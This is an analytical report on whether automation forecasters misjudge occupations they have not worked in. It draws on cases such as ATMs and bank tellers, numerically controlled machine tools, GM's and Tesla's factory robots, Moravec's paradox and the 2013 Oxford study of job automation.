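# Do forecasters misjudge automation most in occupations they do not understand?

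## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Automation forecasters predict which work machines will take over, how much of it, and by when. They include economists, AI researchers, consultants and government agencies, and other people rely on their forecasts to plan training, write laws or choose a career. Few forecasters have done the jobs they make predictions about. A computer scientist may predict when trucks will no longer need drivers without ever having driven one, and an economist may use a written list of duties to rate how easily a dental hygienist's work could be automated. When such forecasts fail, critics often say the forecasters did not understand the job.

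In this report, an Insider is someone who does or has done the job being forecast, and an Outsider is a forecaster who has not, however much they know about AI. Domain blindness is a forecaster's ignorance of what a job involves, as distinct from ignorance of AI. The claim is that forecasters make their largest errors about jobs they are blind to in this sense, and that the blindness causes those errors. People who make the claim often treat three different possibilities as one. Outsiders might make larger errors than Insiders without erring in any particular direction. They might tend to expect too much automation, which is what most critics have in mind. Or domain blindness might be real but account for little of the total error, because another source of error is much larger.

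The cash machine is one example. By the mid-1970s it could identify a customer from a magnetic stripe, check the balance with the bank's computer and hand out money, which covered the most common part of a bank teller's day. JD Vance, the US vice president, has recalled "very stark predictions" from that decade that hundreds of thousands of tellers would be out of work. According to the essayist David Oks's *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026), a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at the machine and $1.07 at the counter, and the number of machines per million Americans rose from about 31 in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000. But banks continued to employ tellers. The economist James Bessen wrote in an article for ATM Marketplace that a branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but cheaper branches led banks to open more, and the number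 of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Teller numbers did fall after 2010. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in that year and 164,000 in 2022, and blames mobile banking, which took away the reason to visit a branch. His evidence is mostly the timing, along with the concentration of branch losses in wealthier areas, which were more likely to take up digital banking first.

A teller might have forecast some of this better. The labour economist David Autor, whom Oks quotes, says the job survived partly because banks came to value tellers for selling loans and credit cards to customers they knew, and a teller in 1975 might have had some inkling of that side of the work. But working at the counter would not have taught a teller that deregulation would let banks open more branches, or that a computer company would one day sell a phone.

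### Three things a forecast can be about

Technical feasibility is whether a machine could do the work, even if nobody uses one. Adoption is the use of a machine for the work, which depends on cost, law, trust and reorganisation. Displacement is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because machines do the work.

A forecaster in 1975 who thought a machine could hand out cash was right about feasibility. One who expected banks to install such machines everywhere was right about adoption, although most customers at a Citibank branch in Queens in 1977 still preferred to queue for a teller. One who concluded that tellers would soon be gone was wrong about displacement for some 35 years. By 2022 that last forecast looked half right, but a different machine had caused the job losses. The score also depends on which job count is used. The Ford School, the University of Michigan's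 public policy school, puts teller jobs at about 600,000 in 2010, nearly twice Oks's full-time figure for that year.

Forecasters often leave it unclear which of these they mean. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the main methods and found that most rate whether AI could in principle do a Task, meaning one unit of work within an occupation, such as reading a scan or securing a load. These methods leave out cost, incentives, the reorganisation of work and society's decisions. Much of the literature also doesn't distinguish between a machine doing the whole Task, making the worker faster at it, and lowering the skill it requires.

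That blurring matters for displacement. In *Expertise*, the economists Autor and Thompson compared two US occupations whose routine work computers took over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left behind. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving that needs training, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. Inventory clerks kept the counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do, so the job opened up to more people. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another explanation for the accounting clerks, that productivity rose faster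 than demand for what the clerks produced. On either explanation, an exposure index, which scores each occupation by how much of its work a technology could affect, would tend to give the two occupations similar scores, even though employment fell by about a third in one and nearly tripled in the other.

The answer can also depend on how the forecaster defines the occupation. According to Fortune (2026), Excel expanded accounting departments instead of gutting them. That may be true of accountants, but clerks fared worse over the same forty years.

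### What a forecaster can know

Someone who forecasts the automation of a job can draw on knowledge of the job, knowledge of AI, and skill at forecasting, but one person seldom has all three. Knowledge of the job includes which tasks fill the day, which of them tend to go wrong, and who depends on the result. Knowledge of AI covers what current systems do reliably and how fast they have been improving. Skilled forecasters habitually start from how often similar things have happened, express their uncertainty as a number, and revise that number when news comes in. People with a measured record of unusual accuracy across many subjects are called superforecasters, and they may have no special knowledge of either the job or AI.

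Insiders' knowledge can be out of date. A nurse who left the wards in 1995 knows the job as it was then. Programmers' forecasts about their own occupation are also hard to interpret, because many programmers understand both their job and the AI systems that might do it. If a programmer forecasts the automation of programming well, we can't tell from the forecast which knowledge helped.

Published forecasts rely heavily on knowledge of AI. In Epoch AI's table of methods, the ratings come from AI researchers, people recruited online, annotators with experience of GPT models and, in one case, GPT-4. One method uses a survey of workers, but only to learn which tasks they do. Its automation scores are based on AI researchers' judgements.

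### Why ignorance of a job might bias a forecast

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is skill that people use without being able to state it as rules. Most people can recognise a face or keep a bicycle upright but could not explain how. In 2014 Autor built an economic argument on this, which he called Polanyi's paradox. To automate a task in the conventional way, a programmer has to write down its steps, which is impossible if nobody can state them. So computers took over calculation and record-keeping but made much less headway with work that calls for flexibility, judgement and common sense.

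Machine learning has weakened the argument as a guide to what machines can do, because a system that learns from examples needs no written rules. Epoch AI notes that Tasks once rated non-routine have become easier to automate. The argument still holds up as an account of what forecasters overlook. What workers cannot describe will not appear in interviews, job descriptions, or O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their Tasks, on which most exposure indices rest. An Outsider who relies on such material sees the part of the job that people can put into words, judges that a machine could do it, and mistakes that part for the whole job. Much of what is missing is manual and visual work, which is easy for people and hard for machines (Moravec's paradox), so the Outsider is likely to forecast too much automation. Insiders can make the same mistake, because it is easy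 to overlook a skill that takes no conscious effort.

An Outsider who knew how much they didn't understand about an occupation could still forecast well. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does, suggests that people are bad at judging this. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things worked, including a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four, answered a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings went down. They had overrated their grasp of mechanisms by more than their knowledge of facts, film plots, or procedures such as cooking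 pasta. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to pick out how a bicycle's chain runs. One wrong answer looped the chain round both wheels, which would leave the rider unable to steer. More than a quarter of people chose a wrong answer in one study and 43 per cent did in another, NPR Illinois (2015) reported.

Nobody in those experiments judged an occupation, so extending the results from zips to jobs is an inference, though it seems a fair one. Most people have watched teachers and bus drivers at work for years, much as they have looked at bicycles for years, and they mistake that familiarity for understanding. But the evidence also counts against Insiders. Lawson's more expert participants did better but still made mistakes, later studies have found the illusion in experts, and Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, allows that scientists may not be so different from laypeople.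 *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds the worry that people count as their own knowledge whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. A forecaster who gets a fluent description of a paralegal's work from a chatbot may look no further.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a related pattern, the certainty trough, when he studied the engineers of nuclear missile guidance. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect people's confidence in a technology to rise steadily with their closeness to it. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the curve. Uncertainty is lowest among people who use the knowledge without having produced it. It is higher among those who produce the knowledge, because they have seen what can go wrong in the laboratory, and among those who are far from it or committed to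 a rival technology. Brown and Michael found much the same pattern among people involved with xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into humans, but scientists who sounded doubtful as researchers sounded certain as entrepreneurs looking for investment.

MacKenzie's trough concerns distance from a technology, but a forecast of automation also involves the forecaster's distance from the job. An AI researcher can know the technology well and know little about nursing. If confidence varies with distance from a job in the same way, the most confident forecasters of nursing would be people who have seen a little of it, such as a consultant after a week of site visits. That is conjecture, and the most confident forecasters may still be right. People close to a subject can also misjudge it. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes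 less able than the users of their models to spot the models' shortcomings.

### Four explanations of a bad forecast

Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive value means the forecaster expected too much automation. Absolute error is the size of that difference, regardless of direction.

If domain blindness causes the errors, Outsiders should have larger absolute errors than Insiders on the same job, especially in jobs with a lot of unwritten work. Their signed errors should mostly be positive, meaning that they overestimate automation. The direction is less certain than the size, because an Outsider can also be in awe of a profession and think it harder to automate than it is.

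Ignorance of AI's pace would produce a different pattern of errors. It should affect the forecasts of everyone who does not follow the field, for every job including their own, and it should push signed errors below zero while AI is improving quickly. More years in the job would not correct these errors.

Then there is self-interest or pride. People whose income and standing rest on a skill have reason to believe that no machine could match it. On this account the worst errors are those of Insiders about their own jobs, and they are negative, while the same people keep a level head about everybody else's work. (Interest can push the other way among people with something to sell, as with Brown and Michael's entrepreneurs.)

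Finally, a forecaster may be right about technical feasibility but neglect cost, law and demand. The signed errors for adoption and displacement are then positive, because machines that work can still be too expensive or illegal to use, or can make a service so much cheaper that demand for it grows, as happened with bank branches. Insiders and Outsiders are both prone to this mistake. A pharmacist may know which signature the law requires but will have no special insight into how many prescriptions people will want in ten years.

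The direction of a forecasting error therefore does not identify its cause. Domain blindness and neglect of cost, law and demand both lead forecasters to predict too much automation, while ignorance of AI's pace and professional pride both lead them to predict too little. Researchers can separate blindness from neglect by looking at forecasts of technical feasibility alone, which leave out cost, law and demand. They can separate pride from ignorance of AI by looking at what the same Insiders forecast for other people's jobs. Opposite errors can also cancel, so a nurse who underestimates automation out of pride but also ignores what the machines would cost might still forecast accurately.

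### A test that could separate them

It is no use comparing a nurse's forecast of nursing with an economist's forecast of truck driving, because the two people may differ in skill and the two jobs in difficulty. In the ideal test several forecasters each judge several jobs, their own among them, on the same question and for the same date. The scorer allows for each forecaster's average error and each job's average error, and asks whether what remains is smaller where the forecaster is an Insider. As an equation, the absolute error of forecaster *i* on job *j* is

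*e*(*i*, *j*) = *m* + *f*(*i*) + *g*(*j*) + *d* × *s*(*i*, *j*) + chance

where *m* is a baseline error, *f*(*i*) is how much worse or better than others that forecaster generally does, *g*(*j*) is how much harder or easier than others that job is to forecast, and *s*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the job is the forecaster's own and 0 if not. If domain blindness matters, *d* is negative.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a nurse and a programmer each forecast what percentage of the Tasks in nursing and in programming machines will do by a certain date. When the date comes, their absolute errors in percentage points are these:

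| | Nursing | Programming | Forecaster's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Programmer | 25 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Job's average | 17.5 | 25 | 21.25 |

The two forecasters miss by 10 and 20 points on their own jobs, an average of 15. They miss by 30 and 25 points on each other's jobs, an average of 27.5. Their average error is 12.5 points smaller on their own jobs.

Adjusting for each forecaster's average and each job's average gives the same answer. The nurse's average miss is 1.25 points smaller than the overall average of 21.25, and the average miss on nursing is 3.75 points smaller, so with no special knowledge of nursing the nurse should have missed by 16.25. The nurse actually missed by 10, which is 6.25 better. On programming, the programmer should have missed by 26.25 and actually missed by 20, also 6.25 better. Each does 6.25 worse than expected on the other's job. One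 person's record is not enough to measure the own-job advantage, because programming is harder to forecast here. This makes the advantage look like 20 points from the nurse's record alone and 5 points from the programmer's.

The equation only partly separates the rival explanations. Ignorance of AI's pace and poor forecasting skill both make a person worse on most jobs, so they show up mainly in the forecaster's average. Neglect of cost, law and demand shows up in the job's average where everyone shares it. The equation cannot separate pride from knowledge, because pride applies to a forecaster's own job and offsets the benefit of knowing that job, so *d* measures the effect of knowledge minus the effect of pride. Signed errors help here, because Insiders who are both proud and knowledgeable will make small errors, mostly by predicting too little automation.

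Four invented numbers cannot show whether the own-job gap is due to chance, because estimating the overall average, the difference between the people, the difference between the jobs and the gap itself uses all four. A real test needs many people in each occupation, including nurses who follow AI closely, because otherwise the programmer's knowledge of AI may be mistaken for knowledge of programming. It also needs forecasts that can be scored. Most of the methods in Epoch AI's review give relative ratings with no dates, and a 2018 survey of people at machine-learning conferences asked what share of tasks was automatable but did not define the word.

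Without such a test, people argue from cases, and writers choose those cases because the forecasts failed. People still repeat the forecast about bank tellers, while the forecast that banks would install cash machines everywhere came true and became an ordinary fact. A collection of famous failures cannot show how often Outsiders fail, and it leaves out the Insiders who failed just as badly in private. Memory also distorts the forecasts. Brown and Michael point to a common tendency to redefine earlier expectations to fit what happened.

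Many forecasts also cannot be checked yet. In a 2022 survey that Epoch AI describes, 738 AI researchers gave a median of ten years until AI could do every task of a retail salesperson (2032), and about 80 years until the last occupations could be automated. Anyone who scores forecasts before those dates is working with a skewed sample. A 2015 forecast that machines would do some job by 2020 can already be judged right or wrong, but a 2015 forecast that they would not do it before 2060 can so far only have been proved wrong, so cautious forecasters appear in today's record mainly through their mistakes.

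## Factory work: automated plants and Moravec's paradox

Some of the oldest automation forecasts whose target dates have passed are about factory work. Executives, engineers and business magazines made most of these forecasts, which covered the jobs of machinists and assemblers.

### Numerical control and the machinists

A machinist cuts metal parts to match a drawing, steering a lathe or milling machine by hand. After the Second World War, American engineers worked on two ways to make the machine steer itself. In numerical control, someone calculates the cutter's path from the drawing and codes it on a tape that drives the machine. In record-playback, a skilled machinist makes the part once while the machine records the movements, which it then replays to make copies. David Noble describes both in *Forces of Production* (2011), the reissue of a 1980s history he meant as a contribution to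 the labour movement.

Two young engineers at General Electric (GE), Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated record-playback in 1947. It recorded a machinist's movements on tape and reproduced them to within a thousandth of an inch, without a computer or a programmer. Peaslee pointed out that the tape also captured adjustments the machinist made without thinking, such as allowing for a worn tool, so the method could copy tacit knowledge without anybody putting it into words. But GE stopped promoting it after 1949, having accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment. The US Air Force, which wanted intricate aircraft parts, paid for most of the development of numerical control.

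Noble thinks GE dropped record-playback mainly because managers wanted to run the shop floor without depending on machinists. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, objected that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". But customers also complained that small errors crept in during both recording and playback, that the 200 or so electronic tubes looked too complicated for a workshop, and that the system could not make anything a machinist couldn't already make. Holmes had ideas for addressing some of these complaints but no money left to try them.

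The engineers behind numerical control knew little about the work they were replacing. A team at MIT demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. According to Noble, in about a decade on the project they never approached machinists or their unions, though they dealt extensively with managers. They wrote in their final report that a full-time operator "will contribute nothing to the metal-cutting operation" and that preparing the tapes was clerical work. Frank Stulen, an engineer at a partner firm, remembered hearing that they preferred law students to machinists as operators, because machinists would not trust the numbers and would tinker.

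In 1958 Dun's Review, a business magazine, predicted that numerically controlled machines would be half of all machine tools manufactured by 1963. In 1973 the trade magazine American Machinist found that they were less than 1 per cent of the machine tools in use. The prediction was about output, and a machine tool stays in use for decades, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the number of numerically controlled machines in use had grown tenfold since 1963, so no more than about one machine tool in a thousand can have been numerically controlled that year. The share would have been much higher if they had made up half of even one year's output. Some of the optimism came from people with something to sell, and Noble notes that the trade magazines depended on advertising and seldom questioned the makers' claims.

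In 1959 the machines stood idle about 80 per cent of the time, partly because they broke down and partly because it was hard to keep them supplied with tapes. Those that ran had trouble when the metal or the tool varied. A cutter wore down imperceptibly and left a slot half a thousandth of an inch too small. Rough castings differed from one another, and a casting cut flat in the clamp sprang into a curve when released. Operators watched and listened for such problems and slowed the machine by hand. A machinist at Boeing said that without this knowledge of each machine's quirks, all the parts would be scrap. At a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania, John Glavin ran a tape that moved the table while a drill was still seven inches deep in the hole, and the drill flew fifty feet down the shop. Boeing and TRW, an engineering company, eventually raised the pay and job grade of operators whose skill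 the tape was supposed to replace.

The machinists in Noble's book describe these problems precisely, but only after the machines had arrived. The clearest advance warning came from an employer, Ralph Cross, president of a machine tool company, who had experience building large automatic machines. He told an electronics industry audience in 1957 that engineers could not do the job efficiently without the factory worker's know-how. The GE engineers made their own test recordings and, as Holmes recalled, did not tell the union about the project. Some workers refused to believe that any machine could duplicate their skills, and in the long run they were wrong. In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, the economists Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith found that between 1970 and 2010 the industries more exposed to computerised tools raised output per worker and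 employed fewer production workers.

Cost explains a good part of the slow start. Machines designed for the Air Force were too expensive and elaborate for small workshops, and in 1971 about 95 per cent of small businesses in the industry did not own a single numerically controlled tool. Simpler machines, which moved the tool from point to point instead of along a continuous curve, outsold the elaborate ones by about ten to one in the 1960s, although no military programme supported them. A government scheme offered small firms loans of up to 85 per cent of the price, but it made only 66 loans in three years. Cost cannot explain why aircraft factories still needed skilled operators, because the Air Force was paying for the machines there.

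Other writers disagree with Noble, and with one another, about automation's effect on skill. James Bright of Harvard Business School, who studied automated plants in the 1950s, argued in *Does automation raise skill requirements?* (1958) that operators often needed less skill as automation advanced. If he was right, the MIT engineers were early, not simply mistaken. But Bright did not think engineers should plan alone. In advice from his 1958 book, reprinted in DSS News' *Decision Support Systems Wisdom* (2002), he said a design team should draw on manufacturing staff as well as sales, purchasing and product design. Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, concluded instead that automation, where it works, generally seems to enhance human skills. In an exchange of letters about Noble's book, Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die firm in Michigan, wrote that numerical control had raised skills in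 small workshops, and Fallows, who had reviewed the book, doubted that automation almost inevitably lowers them.

### General Motors in the 1980s

In 1979 a small Japanese car cost $1,500 less to make than a similar American one. According to a University of Texas case study, many American executives attributed the difference to cheap labour, and so expected that replacing workers with machines would close the gap. The most committed of them was Roger Smith, who became chairman of General Motors (GM) in 1981 after a career in its finance division. After visiting a Toyota factory, he decided that GM must automate, according to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" at Saginaw, Michigan. GM expected the plant's 4,000 robots to raise productivity and cut up to two years from the company's five-year production cycle. Between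 1980 and 1987 GM spent $42 billion building new factories and re-equipping old ones.

One of those factories was Hamtramck, in Detroit, which GM opened in 1985. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 driverless vehicles for carrying parts, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. Robots smashed cars, dismembered each other, fitted the wrong equipment and sprayed paint in the wrong places. The driverless vehicles often broke down. According to the University of Texas' *Results*, the monitoring computers produced more data than the workers had time to read, so nobody could adjust the robots in time. Many of the failures were in tasks that assemblers do almost without noticing, such as picking the right part for each car, seeing that something is out of place, and stopping.

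GM could compare its own plants with one in Fremont, California, that it shared with Toyota. Toyota's managers ran the plant. They installed little advanced machinery, grouped workers into teams and let them stop the line when they spotted a fault. The University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* credits this way of working with the plant's better results. If that is right, Smith had looked at Toyota's factories and missed what the assemblers contributed, which is a fairly clear case of domain blindness. But their contribution depended on how Toyota had organised the job, so an assembler who had only worked on GM's lines might have missed it too.

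A competing explanation is that GM automated too quickly. According to the University of Texas' *Ford's Approach*, GM gave its managers and workers too little time to master the equipment, while Ford and Chrysler, which were close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s, had to move more cautiously. Product variety is a weaker explanation, because GM had promised that the Saginaw robots would make production more flexible. If the robots could not cope with different cars, the forecast of technical feasibility was wrong. Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail* says Smith embraced automation without understanding its limitations, and reports that GM's market share fell from 48 to 36 per cent during his tenure, though such a fall has many causes. According to Hamilton's *Rosie the Robot* (2018), by 2003 GM's head of North American operations, Guy Briggs, was lamenting that the company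 had spent the decade "counting robots". All of these judgements were made in hindsight, and without a 1985 forecast by a Hamtramck assembler, nobody can say whether the people on the line would have predicted better than Smith.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

In 2017 Elon Musk boasted that Tesla was gaining an advantage over established car makers by programming robots to build cars quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. Car makers already used robots to weld and paint bodies. Tesla assumed that robots could also do much of the final assembly, in which workers fit seats, wiring and trim, and that this would lower costs, Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation* reports. The company aimed to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week in 2018. By the spring it had not reached 2,500 a week, its target for the first quarter, IMD's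 *Tesla's problem* notes.

On 13 April 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation" had been his own mistake and that "Humans are underrated." Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* that he was turning back to human workers. The NZ Herald reported that he blamed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts", which Tesla had removed. That May he gave investors a smaller example. Tesla had built a robot to place mats of fibreglass fluff on the battery packs, but it was very bad at picking up the fluff, which people do easily. Tesla then found that the cars did not need the mats. An assembler who had handled the mats for an hour could probably have warned the engineers that they would be hard for a robot to pick up, but could not have known that the cars did not need them. At the end of June Tesla made 5,000 Model 3s in a week for the first time,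 with help from an extra assembly line in a tent.

Musk had not worked as an assembler, but Tesla already employed thousands of people who had, so the knowledge was available within the company. Coverage of his admission does not include what those workers expected in 2017. Gardner Business Media reports that analysts were not surprised. Financial analysts have rarely done assembly work either, but they could look up what had happened at GM.

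Product variety and the price of robots explain little of Tesla's trouble with the Model 3, because the line built a single model and robots that were supposed to save money held up production. Haste is a better alternative explanation. Musk told CBS that Tesla had put too much new technology into the Model 3 all at once, according to GeekWire. But haste is hard to separate from a poor understanding of the work, since a manager who knew how awkward the work was would probably have introduced the robots more slowly.

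### What Moravec said

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of trouble thirty years earlier, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec's explanation, which AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes at length, was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement are the product of a billion years of natural selection, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. People therefore find catching a ball easy and long division hard, although catching the ball takes far more computation. Computers have not inherited any of this, so how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide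 to how hard it will be for a computer.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), the researcher Ege Erdil argues that this is roughly right but incomplete. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Evolution also can't have stored the skills themselves in our genes, because specifying the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, and the human genome is only a few hundred megabytes. Genes can set out the brain's structure and its way of learning, but a person has to learn the rest within a lifetime. Erdil concludes that the human advantage lies in learning methods, and that it should be greatest for skills that are both ancient and valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and handling objects. Reasoning is too new, and communication was not under much selection until recently, because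 being good at it is of little use among others who are bad at it.

Erdil also argues that the pattern surprises people because we judge a task's difficulty by how much the best people outperform everyone else. A top mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, but at tasks where natural selection has acted strongly for a long time, nearly everybody is good, so those tasks look easy. This suggests a rule of thumb for forecasters that, among tasks that take people equally long to learn, those with the widest gap between the average person and the best should be automated first.

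Following this reasoning, Erdil forecast in December 2024 that the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novel writing, music and digital art, and parts of senior management would be automated early. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would follow later. Working in person would not be enough to protect jobs that need little dexterity, such as teaching and pharmacy.

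### The record up to 2026

The early part of that order has held up well. By late 2026, AI agents were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and had settled long-open problems in mathematics, and chatbots had been writing fluent prose for years. But chatbots could already write prose and code when Erdil made the forecast, so it partly described the present. The late part is harder to judge because nobody yet knows when plumbing will be automated.

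The later part can be partly checked in Detroit. GM now makes electric vehicles at its Hamtramck plant, renamed Factory Zero. In June 2026, Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers* relayed a report that GM had installed about 50 robot arms there to help attach components on the assembly line. Weber's *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (2026) describes them as collaborative robots, which are designed to work near people. The union objected to the robots, but GM had already laid off the 1,300 workers, supposedly temporarily, so the robots may not have caused the layoffs. Attaching components is the sort of work that went wrong in the same plant in 1985. Machines can evidently do some of it now, but 50 arms is few for a plant that opened with 260 robots.

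Warehouses have gone further. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million robots, most of which carry shelves or packages around buildings arranged to suit them. Robots that can pick assorted objects out of a bin have been slower to arrive. Humanoid robots were still limited to demonstrations and small deployments in 2025. In November of that year, Figure, a Californian company, reported on robots that had loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. That work is useful, but it repeats one movement with parts that are all alike, which is much easier than what a machinist does with a rough casting.

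### Is the paradox true?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in January 2026, in the AI as Normal Technology essay, that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers instead remember the interesting mismatches and ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs. Without those two groups, the remaining examples are bound to show that what is hard for one is easy for the other. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the same argument and gives protein folding as an example of a task that is hard for both. Computers have since become very good at predicting protein structures, so such examples can go out of date.

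Computer vision is Narayanan's best counter-example to Moravec's paradox. Researchers used to cite it as proof of the paradox, but around 2012 deep learning, the training of large neural networks, suddenly made computers much better at recognising objects. The main ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. Computer vision also counts against Erdil's version of the paradox, because sight is far older than language, yet computers learned to label photographs several years before they could write a decent essay.

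Erdil treats the paradox as one signal among several, alongside trends in AI progress, so a few exceptions would not invalidate it. A reader's comment on AI as Normal Technology defends the evolutionary explanation more directly by pointing out that a person can carry a cup of coffee downstairs in the dark without spilling it or calculating anything. The example illustrates the paradox well, but Narayanan's objection is that people collect examples that fit it.

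The objection is somewhat weaker when the forecast is about jobs. Employers don't pay people to measure the brightness of images, because machines took over that kind of work as soon as they could, and very few people make a living by reading undeciphered scripts. The tasks people are still paid to do therefore exclude most of those that are easy for both humans and machines, or hard for both. A rule that fails across all conceivable tasks could still be of some use for the tasks that remain, but it would have to be tested on actual jobs.

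Narayanan has a different account of what is hard for AI. Chess has fixed rules and gives instant feedback, whereas no one can immediately tell a computer which of a million legal arguments are good. This fits the progress of 2026 rather well, since mathematics and coding have moved fastest, and proofs and programs can be checked automatically. It fits factory work too, since a robot arm cannot practise on a million real battery packs. Writing fits less well, because there is no automatic check for a good paragraph but there is an enormous amount of text to learn from. Narayanan's essay called open-ended scientific research "very much unsolved". Mathematical results since then do not directly contradict that, but they have made it harder to separate closed problems from open ones.

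Moravec's observation is mainly about machines at a particular time. Tesla's robot would have failed to handle the mats whoever had made the forecast, and a better robot may manage it next year. The forecaster's mistake is to treat the effort a person feels as a measure of how hard the work is for a machine, and experience of the job does not reliably correct it. An assembler picks up a mat with as little thought as Musk would. Assemblers and machinists do know how much the materials vary and how often somebody has to step in, and the engineers at MIT would have learned a lot by asking them. But a forecaster could also have learned of Moravec's warning from a book, without visiting a factory.

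Most forecasters write for a living, so unfamiliarity with the work should not cause them to misjudge how easily writing can be automated. Moravec's reasoning suggests they may misjudge it anyway, because people who find a paragraph hard to write are likely to assume that a computer will too.

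## The 2013 Oxford forecast and its 70 hand-labelled occupations

The best-known forecast of job automation is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. It estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 US occupations, meaning the chance that computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job. Technical writers scored 0.89, and other writers and authors scored 0.038. The paper concluded that about 47 per cent of US employment, some 65 million jobs, was at high risk. Other researchers applied the scores to Germany, Japan, South Africa and dozens of developing countries. By August 2019 Google Scholar listed more than 4,100 citations of the paper, according to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019).

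### From 70 labels to 47 per cent

The forecast grew out of a workshop that Oxford's engineering department hosted in early 2013. With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne picked 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could perform every task in the job, and 0 if not. They allowed for simplifying a task to suit the machine and labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. They marked 37 as automatable, including cashiers, dishwashers, paralegals and accountants, and 33 as not automatable, including nurses, plumbers, clergy and economists.

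Frey and Osborne expected three bottlenecks to hold computers back for a decade or two: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. To compare jobs and score the other 632 occupations, they chose nine O*NET variables to represent these bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation; originality and knowledge of the fine arts for creative intelligence; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others for social intelligence. O*NET rates most of these by the level of skill a job requires, with examples to mark the scale. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as quickly as possible is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

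A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier then extended the 70 labels to all 702 occupations. For each occupation it calculates a number *f* from the labels of the occupations that most resemble it on the nine scales, and converts *f* into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of 2 gives 0.88. An occupation whose nearest neighbours are all labelled 1 gets a high *f*, while one unlike any on the labelled list gets a probability close to 0.5.

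Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7. Those occupations held 47 per cent of US jobs in 2010, while 19 per cent of jobs were in the medium range and 33 per cent were below 0.3. The 47 per cent includes aircraft mechanics, at 0.71, but excludes housekeeping cleaners, at 0.69.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the labels, had it predict the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation that they had labelled automatable and one that they had not, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. So the labels follow a pattern that the classifier can learn from the nine variables. The test doesn't show whether the labels were right, because it compares the classifier only with the labellers' own opinions. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody could settle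 that question until machines had taken over an occupation.

### Where knowledge of the jobs came in

Insiders supplied the forecast's task lists and skill ratings through O*NET, which draws on surveys of the people who do each job. Economists and machine-learning researchers, who were Outsiders to nearly every job they labelled, used what Frey and Osborne called "eyeballing" the lists to judge whether a machine could do those tasks.

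One exception is the job of economist, which they labelled not automatable, while the classifier gave it a 0.43 probability of automation. The economists present may have known something about their work that the nine variables miss, or they may have overestimated how hard it is to automate. We can't tell which from a single label.

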